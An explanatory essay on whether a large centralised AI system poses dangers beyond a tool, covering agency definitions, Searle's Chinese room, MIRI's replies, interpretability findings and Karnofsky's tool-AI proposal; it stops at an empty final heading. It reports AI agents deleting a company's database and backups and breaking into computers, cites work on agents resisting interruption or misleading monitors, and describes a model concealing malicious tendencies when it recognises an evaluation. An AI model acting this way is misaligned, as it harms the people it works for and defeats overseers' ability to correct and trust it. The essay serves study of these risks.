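# Is a large centralised AI system dangerous in a way that a tool is not?

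## What is the difference between a large centralised AI system and a tool?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that takes in text, images or other data and produces predictions, answers or actions. The largest systems run in data centres operated by a handful of companies, and millions of people use the same one at once. Some researchers think such a system would be dangerous in its own right if it became capable enough, whatever its makers and users wanted. Others hold the instrument view, which is that an AI system, however capable, has no goals of its own and serves those of people. On this view, its dangers come from its makers, its users and its faults.

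This question is hard to settle partly because "tool", "agent", "large" and "centralised" each have more than one meaning, and an argument that works for one meaning can fail for another.

### Tools and agents

A tool, in the sense that matters here, is a system whose outputs take effect only when a person chooses to act on them. A route planner is the usual example. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can pick another or ignore the screen, and nothing on the road changes until she turns the wheel. (Holden Karnofsky used Google Maps in this way in 2012, in a passage that the reading-group post *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs* reproduces, when he proposed running even very advanced AI as a tool.)

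An agent is a system that selects and carries out actions towards a goal over many steps. In a self-driving taxi, for example, the passenger only names a destination. The taxi computes a route, steers, brakes, gives way and finds another road when the first is closed.

Calling a system an "agent" does not imply that it is conscious. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science and build an account that requires no human-like mental states. They note that a robot can find its way around a room without having human-like beliefs about it. The seven definitions vary considerably in strictness. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. A 2023 definition requires actions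 that keep contributing to a goal over a long period, without anyone having specified the behaviour beforehand. Arguments about danger concern systems that meet something like this stricter definition.

There is no sharp line between the route planner and the taxi. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or people it works for) dictates, to A.5, where it does everything without oversight. They adapted these grades from car engineers' six levels of driving automation. A route planner fits reasonably well at A.1, where the system automates a single task and humans do everything else. A car that steers and brakes while the driver stays ready to take over would be around A.2. Waymo's taxis get A.4, because they drive themselves in normal conditions while the company monitors them remotely and can help in odd cases. *Defining AI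 Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, repeats a 2025 judgement that no fully autonomous (A.5) agents are in operation.

Autonomy is different from cleverness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022, two grades below the taxi on autonomy. They place it one grade above the taxi on generality, since it can translate, advise and write code, while the taxi can only drive. They describe the chatbot's environment as "mediated", meaning that its outputs reach the physical world only through people who interpret them and act, which is close to the definition of a tool. They still grade its effect on the world above the minimum, because what people read changes what they decide.

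What a system can act on also matters. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, imagine a program that can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day with nobody watching. It is highly autonomous but can do very little. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions.

### Models, weights and instances

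The model is the part of an AI system that has learned something. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment for governments, defines a model as a computer program, often based on machine learning, that processes inputs and generates outputs. Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are mathematical structures of many interconnected nodes. Numbers called weights set the strength of each connection. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs, and developers normally keep them fixed once the model is in use.

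A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly. A developer can keep the file on its own servers or let anyone download it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls a model that anyone can download an open-weight model.

On its own, a language model turns text into more text. Developers make it into an agent by adding software called scaffolding, which gives the model a task and a list of available actions, such as searching the web or running code. The model outputs text naming one of these actions, and the scaffolding performs it and adds the result to the text. The model then processes the longer text and outputs the next action. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it.

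Engineers call the browser and the code runner "tools", but a model with "tool use" is less of a tool, in the sense above, than the same model without it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products on the market, used roughly this distinction to define an agent. To qualify, a product had to make at least three tool calls reliably without step-by-step instructions and have write access to a computer, so that it could change things as well as look them up.

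Without the loop, the same weights only answer questions. This is why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that one underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its scaffolding and where it runs. For present systems, then, whether something is a tool or an agent often depends on the software around the model as well as the weights.

An instance is one running copy of a model with its own task and its own context, which is the text it has received and produced so far. Two instances of the same model have identical weights but different contexts. One might be drafting a lease in Lisbon while another looks for a bug in a game in Seoul, and neither has any information about the other unless the software connects them. A server can load the weights once and process many contexts at the same time, so running thousands of instances does not require thousands of copies of the weights.

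### Large in what sense, centralised in what sense

The scale of an AI system can mean its training compute (the amount of calculation used to produce the weights), its model size (the number of weights) or the number of instances running. Training compute and model size tend to grow together, since a bigger model needs more calculation for each piece of training data, though a developer can also train a small model for a very long time. The number of instances depends on how many chips the operator has and how much work customers send, so it can multiply in a week without any change to the weights. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of an agent whose effect on the world rises sharply when it is built into a service with hundreds of millions of users.

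"Larger systems are more dangerous" combines several claims. Someone who fears that training produces unintended goals should look at training compute and model size. The number of instances matters more if the fear is that one system could do the work of an army or a civil service.

Centralisation can mean that one decision-maker directs everything the system does, that all of it runs on one set of weights, or that one owner can alter it, restrict it or switch it off.

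Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic and one of the products in the 2025 index, is centrally owned but has no single decision-maker inside the service. Anthropic is the only owner and does not publish the weights. It offers several models, and everyone using a given model draws on the same weights. Each session takes instructions from its own user and works on that user's files. A user may put several sessions onto one job, but no common plan connects them to other users' sessions, so the service as a whole does not pursue a single purpose.

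The other two kinds of centralisation are real, however. A flaw in the weights is present in every session that uses them, and the owner can change how all of those sessions behave with one update. Agents sold under different brands also tend to share models. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on three model families, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A customer who buys from several companies to spread the risk may therefore be buying the same weights several times. A decentralised arrangement is also conceivable, in which general intelligence arises from many limited agents and does not reside in any one of them. Some writers call this patchwork AGI (artificial general intelligence).

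### Bostrom's four types, and the singleton

Much of the older literature uses terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about systems that far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. He sorts them into four types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-term objectives. A tool is a system that was not designed to pursue goals.

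Bostrom's definition of a "tool" is narrower than the one above in one respect. His depends on whether the system pursues goals, while the one above depends on whether a person stands between the output and its effect. An oracle that has goals but is confined to answering questions would be a tool under the definition above but not under Bostrom's. According to *Superintelligence 15*, an earlier set of notes from the same reading group, Bostrom thinks there is only a fine line between genies and sovereigns and that each type could more or less emulate the others. On that view, the types differ in how the system is kept under control, but not in what it could ultimately do.

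*AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) has since used "genie" for agents already in use that finish a task in a way nobody wanted. In April 2026, one of these agents ran into a problem during a routine job at a company and deleted the company's database and all the backups.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could block any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation. A superintelligent machine might be a singleton, but so might a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic, and a singleton can contain many independent agents with their own goals. No AI system or company is close to being one. The term is useful because it describes the extreme of centralisation, in the sense of having one decision-maker.

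### What would make a danger distinctive

Ordinary tools already carry risks of misuse, accident and dependence. A stalker can use a route planner, an out-of-date map can send a driver towards a bridge that is no longer there, and people who always follow the screen may never learn the streets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups the risks of general-purpose AI in roughly the same way, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last of which include harm to human autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* lists over-reliance as a risk even at the lowest level of autonomy. Bostrom grants that an oracle might work exactly as intended and still serve a bad user.

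The 2026 safety report also lists loss of control under malfunctions, next to unreliability. Someone who holds the instrument view would agree with that classification. One of the main questions in the dispute is whether loss of control is just another malfunction or something that only a certain kind of system can cause.

A danger is distinctive to a large centralised AI system if it goes beyond what an equally capable tool would bring. This is hard to judge from observation alone, because new systems tend to be more capable, more autonomous and more widely used all at once. Three comparisons can help, each of which varies one thing and holds capability fixed.

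Feng and colleagues show how to compare a system that pursues goals with one that only answers. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, and describe five levels of it while keeping the model, its software, its environment and the user's request the same. In their example, the user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At the lowest level, the user plans the research and the system offers search queries and summaries. At the middle level, the system does the planning and the work, and the user can comment or pause it but may have no means of taking over. At the highest level, the user only observes. If danger rises with the level of autonomy, greater capability cannot be the reason. "Capability" here has to mean how well the system performs a task, not how much it gets done, since a system that must ask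 before every step will do less in a day. Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot often does harm through a user who acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote, while an agent can break into a website directly.

The same total capability could sit in a single AI system or be spread across many independent ones. Bostrom's discussion of singletons gives reasons to fear both arrangements. When one state among many goes wrong, others may overtake it or intervene, and some of its people can leave. If the only decision-making agency goes wrong, none of this is possible, and "all the eggs are in one basket". But independent powers can fall into arms races that a single agency would prevent. The answer may differ again if "one system" means one set of weights or one owner, rather than one decision-making agency.

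Another comparison is between *control by a few people and control by many*. The system is the same in both cases and does as it is told, but the number of people who can give it orders differs. Bostrom's example is a state, an elite group or an individual that gains a decisive technological advantage, such as superintelligence, and uses it to harm everyone else. Someone who holds the instrument view can fully accept this danger, because the system still serves human ends. A system with no goals and no ability to act could therefore be quite safe on the first comparison and still be very dangerous on this one.

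## Does an AI system need a mind to be dangerous on its own account?

People who hold the instrument view often defend it by arguing that a computer, like a hammer, cannot want to hurt anyone, so any harm it does must trace back to a person. The philosopher John Searle made the best-known version of this argument in his October 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books. He concluded that computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves" were not a real danger.

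His reasoning rests on three premises:

1. A malicious superintelligence is a danger only if its malicious motivation is real.
2. Real motivation requires consciousness.
3. Computers have no consciousness, and no program can give them any.

If all three are true, no computer will ever set out to destroy humanity on its own initiative. Searle still thought computers could be dangerous. He could easily imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill everyone in sight, but the motive would be the programmer's.

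### The Chinese room

Searle's argument that computers lack consciousness goes back to a thought experiment he published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the rulebook prescribes and passes them back. The rulebook is so good that the people outside think he is fluent, yet he does not understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program likewise manipulates symbols by their shape (syntax) without access to their meaning (semantics), so running the right program cannot be enough for understanding.

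A common reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of the room, as a processor is one part of a computer, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outside the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his brain would be running a second system that does understand Chinese, and that he might have no access to what it understands. Philosophers still disagree about this. At most, the reply shows that the thought experiment fails to prove that computers lack understanding, which is no reason to think that any computer has it.

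Searle gave further support for his view when he answered a letter from the philosopher Luciano Floridi in the same magazine. He argued that the information in a conscious mind exists whether or not anyone observes it, while the information in books, computers and temperature gauges exists only because conscious minds can read it. Woodruff, in *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*, illustrates the point from Searle's review with a computer that adds 2 and 2 and outputs 4, which means nothing without a human to interpret it.

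Searle may be right that symbols mean nothing until someone interprets them, but they can have effects without being interpreted. His point fits a tool, whose outputs take effect only when a person acts on them, better than it fits an agent. A gauge wired to a boiler can turn on the heating in an empty house. When scaffolding runs code that a model has written, the code deletes the file or makes the payment whether or not anyone has read it.

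### Harm without malice

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, thinks Searle's conclusion about danger fails even if the Chinese room argument succeeds. Searle had admitted that a computer program might in principle duplicate the complete outward behaviour of a human brain. Häggström starts from there. Such a duplicate would contain structures that function as beliefs and desires, even if it felt nothing. He calls these z-beliefs and z-desires, after the philosophers' "zombie", a being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. A person can come to want Manchester United to win the league or, in principle, to want humanity gone. Her duplicate can form the matching z-desire and will act on it just as she would.

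For readers who find brain duplicates far-fetched, he gives the example of chess. A chess program has a function that scores the position at the end of each line of play it calculates. The program tunes this function by playing many fast games against itself and keeping the settings that win. It may come to give high scores to positions that combine certain pawn structures with both rooks on the c-file, and will then tend to move its rooks there, though no programmer told it to. An opponent who insists that the program does not really want its rooks on the c-file must still respond to those moves.

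Häggström then asks why a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips (Bostrom's example) could not form a z-desire to get rid of the humans who would stop it. The chess program only partly supports this possibility. It shows that a system without consciousness can acquire subgoals nobody programmed. But those subgoals concern only the chess game, and the programmers did want the program to win. Extending the example to a machine that attacks people also requires instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means.

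Even so, Häggström's reply shows that Searle's premise about malice is ambiguous. On one reading, it is true by definition, because nothing can be malicious without real malice, but it doesn't cover a machine that feels nothing and still does everything a malicious one would do. On the other reading, it covers that machine too, but it is false because the damage is the same. Searle's argument supports only the first reading, though he needs the second to reassure anyone.

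In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied to both Searle and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had called AI "a tool, not a threat". Brooks's case was more empirical than Searle's. He thought people badly underestimated how hard it would be to build machines with a will of their own, though he did not say it was impossible, and that thirty years of spectacular luck might produce AI with "the intentionality of a lizard". According to MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, both men were attacking a scenario that Bostrom had not proposed, in which a machine becomes more and more human until it resents its masters. Bostrom had in mind a system that is very good at planning, meaning it compares possible sequences of actions and carries out the ones that score best. His book takes no position on whether a superintelligence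 would have experiences. According to a footnote, he thinks that a machine could have "true intentionality", but that this seems irrelevant to his concerns.

Searle wrote that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of anything. MIRI asks the reader to imagine being trapped on a giant board where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that crushes people. Anyone in that position would care which outcomes the computer tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so. Whether it met the definition of a chess player would hardly matter. Similarly, hikers can predict how bears will behave without settling whether bears are conscious.

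MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on how an AI system could be dangerous without malice. Suppose a system can adjust *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because the objective does not constrain them. For example, a delivery firm might tell its scheduling system to minimise the time from order to doorstep. If the objective leaves out the drivers' sleep, and an hour less sleep saves a minute on deliveries, the system will keep cutting their sleep until they have none left. Russell's worry is about the quality of the system's decisions when its objective omits something people care about, and it does not depend on the system being conscious.

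MIRI also cites a real case. In 2012, defective code in Knight Capital's trading algorithms made millions of automated trading decisions in forty-five minutes, which cost the firm $440 million. The algorithms efficiently did something their programmers had not intended. But someone who holds the instrument view can accept this and call it a malfunction. The case is good evidence that harm does not require a mind, but few people doubted that, and it gives little evidence of a danger beyond that of a faulty tool.

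MIRI's case for the further danger depends on planning ability. An invasive species with good strategies for seizing limited resources can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them. A machine that was indifferent to people and planned well enough might do the same.

In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers sets consciousness aside and, for the purposes of his argument, defines intelligence by behaviour, meaning the outputs a system produces. A system whose outputs were superintelligent in this sense would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. Chalmers has spent much of his career on consciousness and considers it important, but he does not need it to discuss what such machines would do.

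Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, objects to Searle's claim that external behaviour is irrelevant unless the inner processes are right. Searle was writing about the project of building an artificial brain, where the claim makes some sense, but Hibbard thinks it is backwards as a guide to danger. He points out that self-driving cars can hurt people, and that Google worked hard to make its own cars safe.

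Consciousness could still matter indirectly, because it may be that nothing can plan as well as a human without it. MIRI concedes that this is possible, and *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher, treats it as an open question. If it were true, and if computers could never be conscious, no computer would become capable enough to be dangerous in Bostrom's way. Searle cannot use this argument, since he granted that a program might duplicate everything a brain outwardly does. The argument also relies on a prediction about what computers will never be able to do, and such predictions have often been wrong.

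### Motives without feelings

Searle's remaining premise is that real motivation requires consciousness. Computer scientists usually define goal-directed behaviour without reference to consciousness. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) sets three conditions for an agent: it generates actions towards an objective, it represents how actions lead to outcomes, and it adapts when that relation changes. A thermostat does not meet these conditions because it only reacts to the temperature and has no model of the physics its designers knew. If an electrician crossed the wires so that the signal for heat turned on the cooler, the room would get colder and the thermostat would keep signalling for heat. A system that met all three conditions would learn what the signal now does and switch to the other one.

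*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) separates agency from intelligence as well as from consciousness. Its examples are bacteria and the Venus flytrap, whose internal states and biological objectives organise their behaviour.

Searle could reply that these definitions change the subject, because they describe things that behave *as if* they had motives. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that there was much more to having a motive than that. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described three ways of predicting what something will do. We can work from its physics, or from its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour it was set for. Or we can take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expecting it to do whatever serves those wants.

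The intentional stance is the only practical way to predict what a strong chess program will do. Nobody can work out its next move from the voltages in its chips, and reading the code is not much better. But anyone who assumes that the program is trying to win and knows the position on the board can rule out most of the legal moves. Dennett held that to have beliefs and desires is just to be something whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. Many philosophers find that too broad, since even a thermostat would then "want" the room to be at 20 degrees. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a very simple case and thought it differed from a person only in degree.

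People who have to guard against an AI system should assume it is pursuing a goal if that assumption predicts what it will do next and nothing simpler does. They can do this without going as far as Dennett. The assumption is less useful the less consistent the system is, and it would be little help with a system whose choices changed with the wording of each request.

Companies are a more familiar example of things that have goals but no feelings. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right, and they base part of their case on a puzzle about voting. Suppose a company will build a factory only if demand is rising and the site is safe, and its three directors vote as follows.

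| | Is demand rising? | Is the site safe? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a company that followed the majority on every question would contradict itself. To act coherently, it needs some rule, such as voting on the two reasons and letting the results determine the decision. Under that rule the company builds the factory, although two of its three directors oppose it. List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgements and aims can differ from those of its members.

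Chai and Railton use corporations in a similar way. A corporation can outlive all its members, hold property that belongs to none of them and stay politically neutral when its members are not. Courts can fine it or break it up. None of this requires us to suppose that a corporation has a unified psyche or moral emotions.

If corporations have aims and feel nothing, an agent can have motives without being conscious. Searle could answer that a corporation gets its aims from the conscious people inside it, so consciousness is still needed somewhere. This is reasonable, though the factory shows that a corporation's aims can differ from those of its people, since two of the three people concerned did not want it built. The argument is then no longer about consciousness, but about whether a machine's goals, which it may well have, are really those of the people who built it or gave it orders.

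### Whose goals are they?

The instrument view today usually holds that AI is a tool because it lacks the capacities of an agent. Anoush Margaryan (2025) argues this in *AI is not an agent*, a response to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had said on television that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". She reserves the word "agent" for something that acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and she writes that machines are "currently not capable" of this. In her view, people use machines to pursue their own purposes and should keep them firmly under control.

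The word "currently" makes this a claim about the state of the technology, which could change. If forethought means comparing plans before acting on one, it is probably already the weakest item on the list. Self-reflection is a harder test. Margaryan also thinks tools can be dangerous. She warns that people may become dependent on AI, which could diminish their autonomy.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, object to looking for agency inside the machine. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a status that emerges from social interactions and can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They also see a motive behind the fashion for calling AI models "agentic". The public may be slower to blame the company that made a model if people believe the model itself acted.

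That is a good reason to be suspicious of the label in a press release. But it concerns who is responsible for a system's actions and doesn't settle how the system will behave, since a company might be entirely to blame for an agent it can no longer stop.

Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree, along seven dimensions. An agent represents its surroundings and its options. It has or acquires goals, assigns expected values to its options, and chooses between them. It plans over time, learns when results differ from what it expected, and does all of this more or less without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards the light and a robotic vacuum cleaner both score low on most of these dimensions, but higher than a grain of sand drifting in a current.

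Chai and Railton agree with the instrument view that the goals of present systems mostly come from people, but the systems fill in the sub-goals and plans. An agent asked to buy a cinema ticket might check the schedules, look up reviews, consider what its user has liked before and pay, all without further prompting. Chai and Railton see much of the risk in this freedom. An agent pursuing a goal that a person gave it might plan to prevent people from interrupting it, to mislead those monitoring it or to direct resources to itself. They add that for now the greatest threat may still come from how humans design, use and misuse these systems.

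*Critique of Agent Model* (2026) draws a sharper distinction between "agentic" and "agentive" systems. An agentic system gets its competence from workflows that engineers have built around it, such as the scaffolding described in the previous section. In an agentive system, goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning are all internal. Today's coding agents are agentic, so the instrument view fits them fairly well on this account. But the paper also proposes an architecture that would put all five inside the model, under human oversight. Present systems are therefore agentic because of how they are engineered, which could change.

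*Against Coercion* (2026) sets further requirements, including a stable personality, activity that the system starts by itself and a drive towards self-preservation. Even these describe how a system functions and do not require it to feel anything.

"Having its own goals" can mean that nobody gave the system its goals, or that the goals are part of the model rather than the software around it. For danger, it matters more whether the person who set a goal can still take it back. People get many of their goals from evolution and their parents, and we still regard those goals as their own. A passenger in a self-driving taxi might change her mind on the way to the airport. If the taxi turns round when she asks, she still controls its goal. If it locks the doors and drives on, it is dangerous to her even though she chose the destination.

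So even if the instrument view is right about where a goal came from, that doesn't guarantee that anyone controls it. Researchers can also test this version of the question by giving a system a task and then trying to call it off.

A system with firmer goals of its own could also be safer in some respects. According to *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, it would be better to delegate work to a system with an internal drive towards the right objective than to one that only reacts to its immediate context, provided someone had first established that the drive was there. Chai and Railton point out that an AI system completely obedient to a malevolent user would not be safe. They compare such a system with children, who from the age of three or four start to resist adult requests that they see as harmful or unfair.

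### Could a larger system acquire a mind?

When Searle wrote his review, discussion of machine consciousness relied almost entirely on argument. Researchers can now examine what happens inside a language model as it works, and in 2026 a team at Anthropic reported a structure that resembles one some neuroscientists identify with consciousness in humans.

Global workspace theory holds that the brain does most of its work, such as keeping the body upright or parsing a sentence, in specialised processes without awareness. On this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that many of these processes can read. Consciousness here means *access consciousness*, in which information is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. *Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience, such as what a pain feels like. It is disputed whether access consciousness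 brings phenomenal consciousness with it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each piece of the text. The team wanted to know which patterns in these vectors the model was in a position to put into words. They measured how a small change in a vector at one layer would alter the vectors at the last layer, which determine the words that come out:

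J_ℓ = average of ( ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t )

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at that position or any later one. The team averaged these derivatives over many positions and a thousand prompts, to separate what the model is generally disposed to say from what it happened to say on one occasion. When applied to a vector in the middle of the model, the method produces a short list of words that the model is poised to use, whether or not it ever does. The team called the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of derivatives, and called the patterns it picks out the J-space.

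The patterns did more than prepare speech. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7, although neither number appeared in the sentence. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the team replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered French when asked what language the passage was in, and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the old currency. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Anthropic reports that with the J-space blocked altogether, Claude still interacted normally and recalled simple facts but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

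Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, and in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they disagree more about what the finding means than about the finding itself. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory, call the finding a landmark. They think Claude has many of the ingredients that point to some degree of consciousness, if consciousness is a matter of function. They also list differences from the brain: Claude has no body, its conversations leave no lasting memory, and it largely lacks the self-sustaining loops of activity that keep information in the human workspace.

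Four AI consciousness researchers, writing in the same collection, consider this the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of work has produced so far, though they remain very uncertain about phenomenal consciousness. Anthropic was studying its own product, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the results on an open-weight model.

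This does not show that size produces minds. Nobody designed the workspace, and nothing in the training explicitly called for it. Dehaene and Naccache think it appeared because it is useful for flexible planning, which would make it a product of training rather than size. To show that size was responsible, researchers would have to compare models that differed in size but were otherwise as alike as possible.

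The kind of training matters. The model had a workspace before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After post-training, the workspace also held the assistant's reactions to a user's message, such as concern about safety, while the model was still reading it.

Making a system larger by running more instances is even less likely to create a single mind. The J-space consists of patterns in the processing of one context, so a thousand instances working on different contexts would have a thousand separate workspaces. They could exchange messages, as the departments of a company do, and might become a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. But they could pursue a common aim without all their information coming together in any one place.

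Stronger evidence of this kind would probably not settle the argument with Searle, who could say that a workspace made of software is still only symbol manipulation. The evidence should have more effect on people who think that consciousness depends on how a system is organised. If flexible planning does need a workspace, then on their view the systems most capable of planning would also be the most likely to be conscious.

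Developers could use findings like these as safety warnings without knowing whether a model feels anything. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that researchers had trained to be prone to writing malicious code, and found the words "secretly" and "trick" in its J-space. In other tests, the J-space held words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised an evaluation. When the team removed those patterns, the model could show malicious tendencies that it had been concealing.

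### What depends on the answer

The dispute about minds affects who is held responsible when an AI system causes harm. Chai and Railton expect responsibility to lie with the system's producer or user for the near future. They describe a harder case, in which a self-driving car that has passed every safety standard causes an accident even though its human co-pilot takes due care. Since neither the producer nor the co-pilot seems to be at fault, they suggest that penalising the AI agent itself might make sense. Limiting its resources or freedom of action could teach it to behave differently. The agent would not have to feel sorry, but it would have to be able to learn, and a court would have to be able to identify it. Identifying it is difficult when the program runs partly in the cloud and its maker keeps updating it. On Timaite and Castelle's view, calling the car an agent would be a social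 decision about accountability, and the manufacturer would have an interest in that decision.

Consciousness matters most for moral status. If an AI system can suffer, people may owe it something, and deleting or retraining it might wrong it. MIRI notes that if people discovered that an AI was conscious, they would have to count its welfare, though its likely effects on their own welfare would not necessarily change. But people who believed that a system could suffer might be slower to switch it off when it became dangerous.

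People's beliefs about a system's goals also affect how well they predict its behaviour. An engineer who thinks of an agent as a text predictor that sometimes slips will expect scattered mistakes, and may look for them one at a time. If the agent is pursuing a goal, its mistakes will tend to point in the same direction, and blocking one route may lead it to try another. This difference matters to anyone designing safeguards. They can investigate it by observing what the system does under varied conditions, with the help of methods like the Jacobian lens, and the Chinese room argument has no bearing on it.

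Whether an AI system has a mind doesn't change the harm it causes. When AI agents break into a company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the company has the same damage to repair whether or not the agents are conscious.

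## Would a very capable system stay a tool if it were built as one?

Since an AI system can do harm without having a mind, one precaution would be to build systems that only give advice and leave all actions to people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. He thought the institute had spent years worrying about AI agents and neglected AI tools.

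Karnofsky described each kind of system as a procedure with two steps. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, quotes both procedures in *Tools versus agents*, his reply to the proposal. A tool would:

1. work out which action, A, would maximise some parameter, P, given a data set, D;
2. summarise the result for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions would also give a high P.

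An agent would:

1. do the same calculation;
2. carry out A.

Karnofsky argued that in almost all software, programmers can separate the two steps and choose what the second one is. Watson, the IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could as easily have displayed its best candidate answers with a score for each. The tool's procedure doesn't instruct it to bring about a high value of P in the world, so he saw no reason to expect deception. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first, but it would display that option openly. He thought this should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes this passage and then argues against it.

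### A plan to end an epidemic

Suppose a health ministry asks a very capable tool for a plan to end an epidemic. P is the number of infections avoided over the next year, and D contains case records, travel data, hospital capacity and vaccine stocks. The tool generates thousands of plans, predicts the infections under each and ranks them. The top-ranked plan vaccinates dock workers in three ports, closes secondary schools for five weeks and replaces the current vaccine with one based on a slightly different protein.

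The tool prints the plan, a week-by-week forecast and the next-best plans, whereas an agent would now order the vaccine and send out the closure notices. The minister wants to keep the schools open, so she picks the fourth-ranked plan and accepts two thousand more infections.

The pause before anyone acts is valuable, but things can still go wrong in several ways. The ministry might specify the aim badly. If P depends on confirmed cases, a very effective plan is to stop testing. If it depends only on infections, the best plan might be to lock everyone indoors for a year. Armstrong imagines asking a superintelligent system to prevent human suffering and getting a long list of ways to kill everyone. He grants that even this list would be useful, because people could correct the aim and ask again, whereas an agent would already have started acting. But the list might not include an acceptable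 plan.

A plan can also be too complex to check. The ministry can judge a proposal to close schools for five weeks, but it would struggle to judge the kind of plan Armstrong expects from such a system, with four hundred steps that include running a certain program, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician. The minister would have to rely on a summary, and Armstrong thinks the ability to summarise is nearly the entire problem. Somebody has to specify what makes a summary good. If the tool scores summaries by whether people will later agree they were accurate, a plan that altered people's minds afterwards would score well, whatever else it did.

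People can sometimes test a plan without understanding it. No minister could tell from a protein sequence whether it would make a good vaccine, but laboratories can run trials. Gwern, summarising Bostrom, notes that some mathematical answers are easy to check even if they were hard to find. But the ministry can't run a trial of a policy that it will apply once, to the whole country.

Finally, approval can become routine, and the ministry then has something very close to an agent even though nobody has changed the software. After forty good plans in a row, the minister will probably sign the forty-first without reading it, and her staff may no longer have the skill to judge it. Gwern compares this with drivers who follow satellite navigation, and reports signs that heavy workloads were turning the human overseers of American military drones into rubber stamps.

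All of these failures can happen even if the tool has no goals. Someone who holds the instrument view would reasonably blame the ministry or the programmers.

### Is planning already the dangerous part?

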